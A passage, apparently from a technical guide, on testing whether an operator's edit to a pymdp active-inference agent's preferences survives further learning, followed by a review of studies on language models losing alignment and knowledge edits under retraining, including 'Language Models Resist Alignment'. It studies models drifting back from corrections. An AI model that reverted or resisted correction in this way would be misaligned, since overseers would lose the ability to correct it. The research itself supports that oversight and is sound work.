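**G's share in C** is the count for G divided by the total. The operator should calculate it from the counts the planner uses, converting them first if C holds logarithms. The maze demo in pymdp assigns 2 to a reward, −3 to a shock and 0 to neither, so the reward's share after conversion is 0.88. The operator should also record the total count and H's share, which shows whether the agent is returning to its old preference.

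**How often the agent brings about G** is the fraction of recent trips on which its own choice led to G, leaving out any G that would have occurred anyway. The operator should also record the probability the agent gave to each policy, because its choices can look perfect for most of a gradual decline and then change abruptly. pymdp's planning function has a default γ of 16. With that setting, equal habits and only H and G to choose between, the agent turns right more than 99.9% of the time until G's share falls to about 0.61, and less than 0.1% of the time once it is below 0.39.

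**What the model predicts for each policy.** For each turn, the operator calculates the probabilities that the agent's A and B give to H, G and failure, and compares them with the true rates in the simulator. In pymdp, compute_expected_state and compute_expected_obs calculate the predicted probabilities. An overall accuracy score for B is not enough, because an agent can predict most of its world well and still be wrong about the gate. The operator should also save each policy's expected free energy, which pymdp reports with the sign reversed, so a higher pymdp score is better.

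### Reading the results

Together, the measures separate failures that look the same from outside:

| G's share in C | Trips that reach G | Forecast for turning right | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | Accurate | The edit has held so far |
| Falling | Falling | Accurate | The agent is learning its old preference again |
| Falling | Steady | Accurate | A high γ is hiding the decline |
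| Steady | Falling | Accurate | A habit has taken over, or γ has dropped |
| Steady | Falling | Too pessimistic | Errors in A or B make G look out of reach |
| Steady | Falling, though the agent still turns right | Too optimistic | The world has changed and the agent hasn't yet learned this |
| Sudden jump | Any | Any | Something restored old values, or the operator edited the wrong array |

Behaviour can revert for several reasons while C stays intact, and the operator can tell them apart by replacing one part at a time in a copy of the failed agent. The earlier agent with equal habits, which believes the gate opens on 20% of trips, turns right 31% of the time at γ = 1. Replacing its B with the true values for a gate that always opens raises this to 91%, whereas resetting E would change nothing. In an agent held back by an old habit, the results would be the other way round.

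These replacements show where the old behaviour is stored now, and the 16 combinations identify which kind of learning put or kept it there. The two results can differ, for example if an agent learned its pessimistic B long before the edit.

If C specifies preferences over hidden states, the operator should also check which observation the likelihood mapping A predicts for the preferred state, in case that state's meaning has shifted.

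### How long to run

The total count (K) just after the edit determines how quickly drift can appear. Without forgetting, observations in fixed proportions have half of their eventual effect on the edit's share after K/η updates, 9% after a tenth as many, and 91% after ten times as many. A reasonable minimum test length is therefore 10K/η updates. If A, B or E has larger totals than C, the slowest of them should set the length.

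A short test can easily pass an edit that is going to fail. Take an agent with counts of 100 for H and 900 for G, a fixed habit of 0.9 for turning left, and γ and η both 1:

| Updates after the edit | G's share in C | Chance of turning right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.86 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 2% |

An operator who required G's share to stay above 0.8 would pass this edit after 100 updates. But in the same test, G makes up only about 40% of the agent's observations, far below its 86% share in C. Comparing these two figures shows the direction in which the preference is drifting long before it settles.

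Even 10K updates can be too few when the drift is slow. In the earlier example where the world imposes H on 10% of steps and γ is 1, the agent on average still favours G after 10K updates. The operator can detect this slow drift by measuring at K/10, K and 10K updates instead of at equal intervals. Here, each tenfold increase in the agent's total count cuts G's average share by about a fifth, so a steady fall across the measurements suggests that the decline will continue.

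Raising the learning rate η tenfold makes the test ten times shorter and leaves the average path much the same, but it makes the results more random, as dividing every count by ten would. Near a tipping point, this added randomness can change whether an edit passes. An accelerated test is useful for finding edits that fail, but the operator should confirm a pass at the real learning rate.

### What happened when researchers retrained corrected language models

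Several groups have corrected a language model, trained it further and checked whether the correction survived. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) corrected Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B by training them on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe replies to users. They then trained the same models on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe replies.

Models that had seen more desirable examples scored better at first, but their scores fell faster once the opposite training began, and they ended up lower. The scores fell steeply, then levelled off. The fall was steeper in larger models of the same family, and in versions of another model with more pre-training (the initial training on a huge body of general text). Ji and colleagues conclude that the models were returning towards what they had learned in pre-training. However, they inferred this from the levelling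 off, since the scores measured only how positive or safe the text was.

In a separate experiment, the researchers saved each model at three points during its corrective training. They then trained earlier versions on text from later ones, and later versions on text from earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier text produced a lower training error in all 27 comparisons, by 0.0002 to 0.096. The researchers take this as evidence that undoing a correction is easier than making it. But the two directions used different text, and the earlier versions' text may have been easier to learn.

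A preference correction with a larger total count should wear away more slowly under the same stream of H, whereas the models with the most corrective training in the main experiment lost it fastest. Ji and colleagues' mathematical explanation is closer to counting, because it treats a trained model as a pool of all its datasets, each weighted by its size. If the pre-training data are 1,000 times as large as the corrective data, a little new data changes the model's fit to the corrective data roughly 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pre-training data. This result depends on an assumption about how the data are distributed, which they describe as the theory's main limitation.

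When an operator adds counts for G on top of a long history of H, the old data still contributes to the agent's preferences (C). Overwriting the counts removes that data, so C has no larger store of old preferences to return to.

Two other studies edited individual facts. Cheng and colleagues compared four groups of models: untouched, edited, fine-tuned (trained further on a new task), and edited then fine-tuned. On one set of facts, fine-tuning all of a model's weights reduced the success rate of edits by an average of 38%, and two lighter methods reduced it by 29% to 30%. The reduction from full fine-tuning ranged from 4.5% in GPT-J to 74% in Llama2, so a result from one model is a poor guide to another.

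Cheng and colleagues also counted the edits that worked before fine-tuning and failed afterwards, since an unchanged success rate could hide some edits failing while others start to work. In one case, 22% of the working edits failed, but the overall success rate fell by only 4.8 percentage points. They attribute such gaps to edits that began to work during fine-tuning. That can't be the whole explanation here, because 99.1% of the edits already worked before fine-tuning. Tracking each edit is still sensible, for the same reason as plotting each run of the junction agent.

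Wen and Zhang compared 50 edited facts with 100 facts that the model had learned in pre-training. Before training the model further, they removed any new training text that contained key words from either set, so the new data did not contradict the edits. Editing itself reduced the model's recall of the pre-trained facts from 100% to about 80%, and recall stayed there during further training. The model generally retained the edited facts less well, and how much less depended on the editing method and the new task.

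The model's confidence after an edit was a poor guide to how long the edit would last. In tests with one editing method, the model gave its edited answers a probability above 99% and its pre-trained answers about 60%, yet it kept the pre-trained answers better. For the junction agent, C is a similarly poor guide because the total count can't be read from it.

When an edit wore away, the original answer often did not come back. Wen and Zhang changed one model's answer about who developed Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple. The probability of "Apple" fell from 0.992 after the edit to 0.049 after 1.2 passes through the new training data. "Intel" had become the most likely answer, and "Microsoft" did not reappear among the top three. Cheng and colleagues found that one erased edit returned to the original answer, while another, which had changed "Paris" to "Philadelphia", became "London".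 All of these edits wore away, but only some of the models drifted back in the sense used here, a difference that a test with only two possible answers would have missed.

These studies give only indirect evidence about agents that learn by counting. One reason is that a network's weights are shared, so training on one subject can damage an edit on another. A counting agent also learns more slowly as its total count grows, while researchers set the size of a network's training steps separately, so nothing in these experiments corresponds directly to K. Finally, the researchers chose all the training data, so the models could not seek out more of what they had preferred before, as an agent with an old habit can. The experiments therefore could not show the feedback that reverses an edit at the junction.
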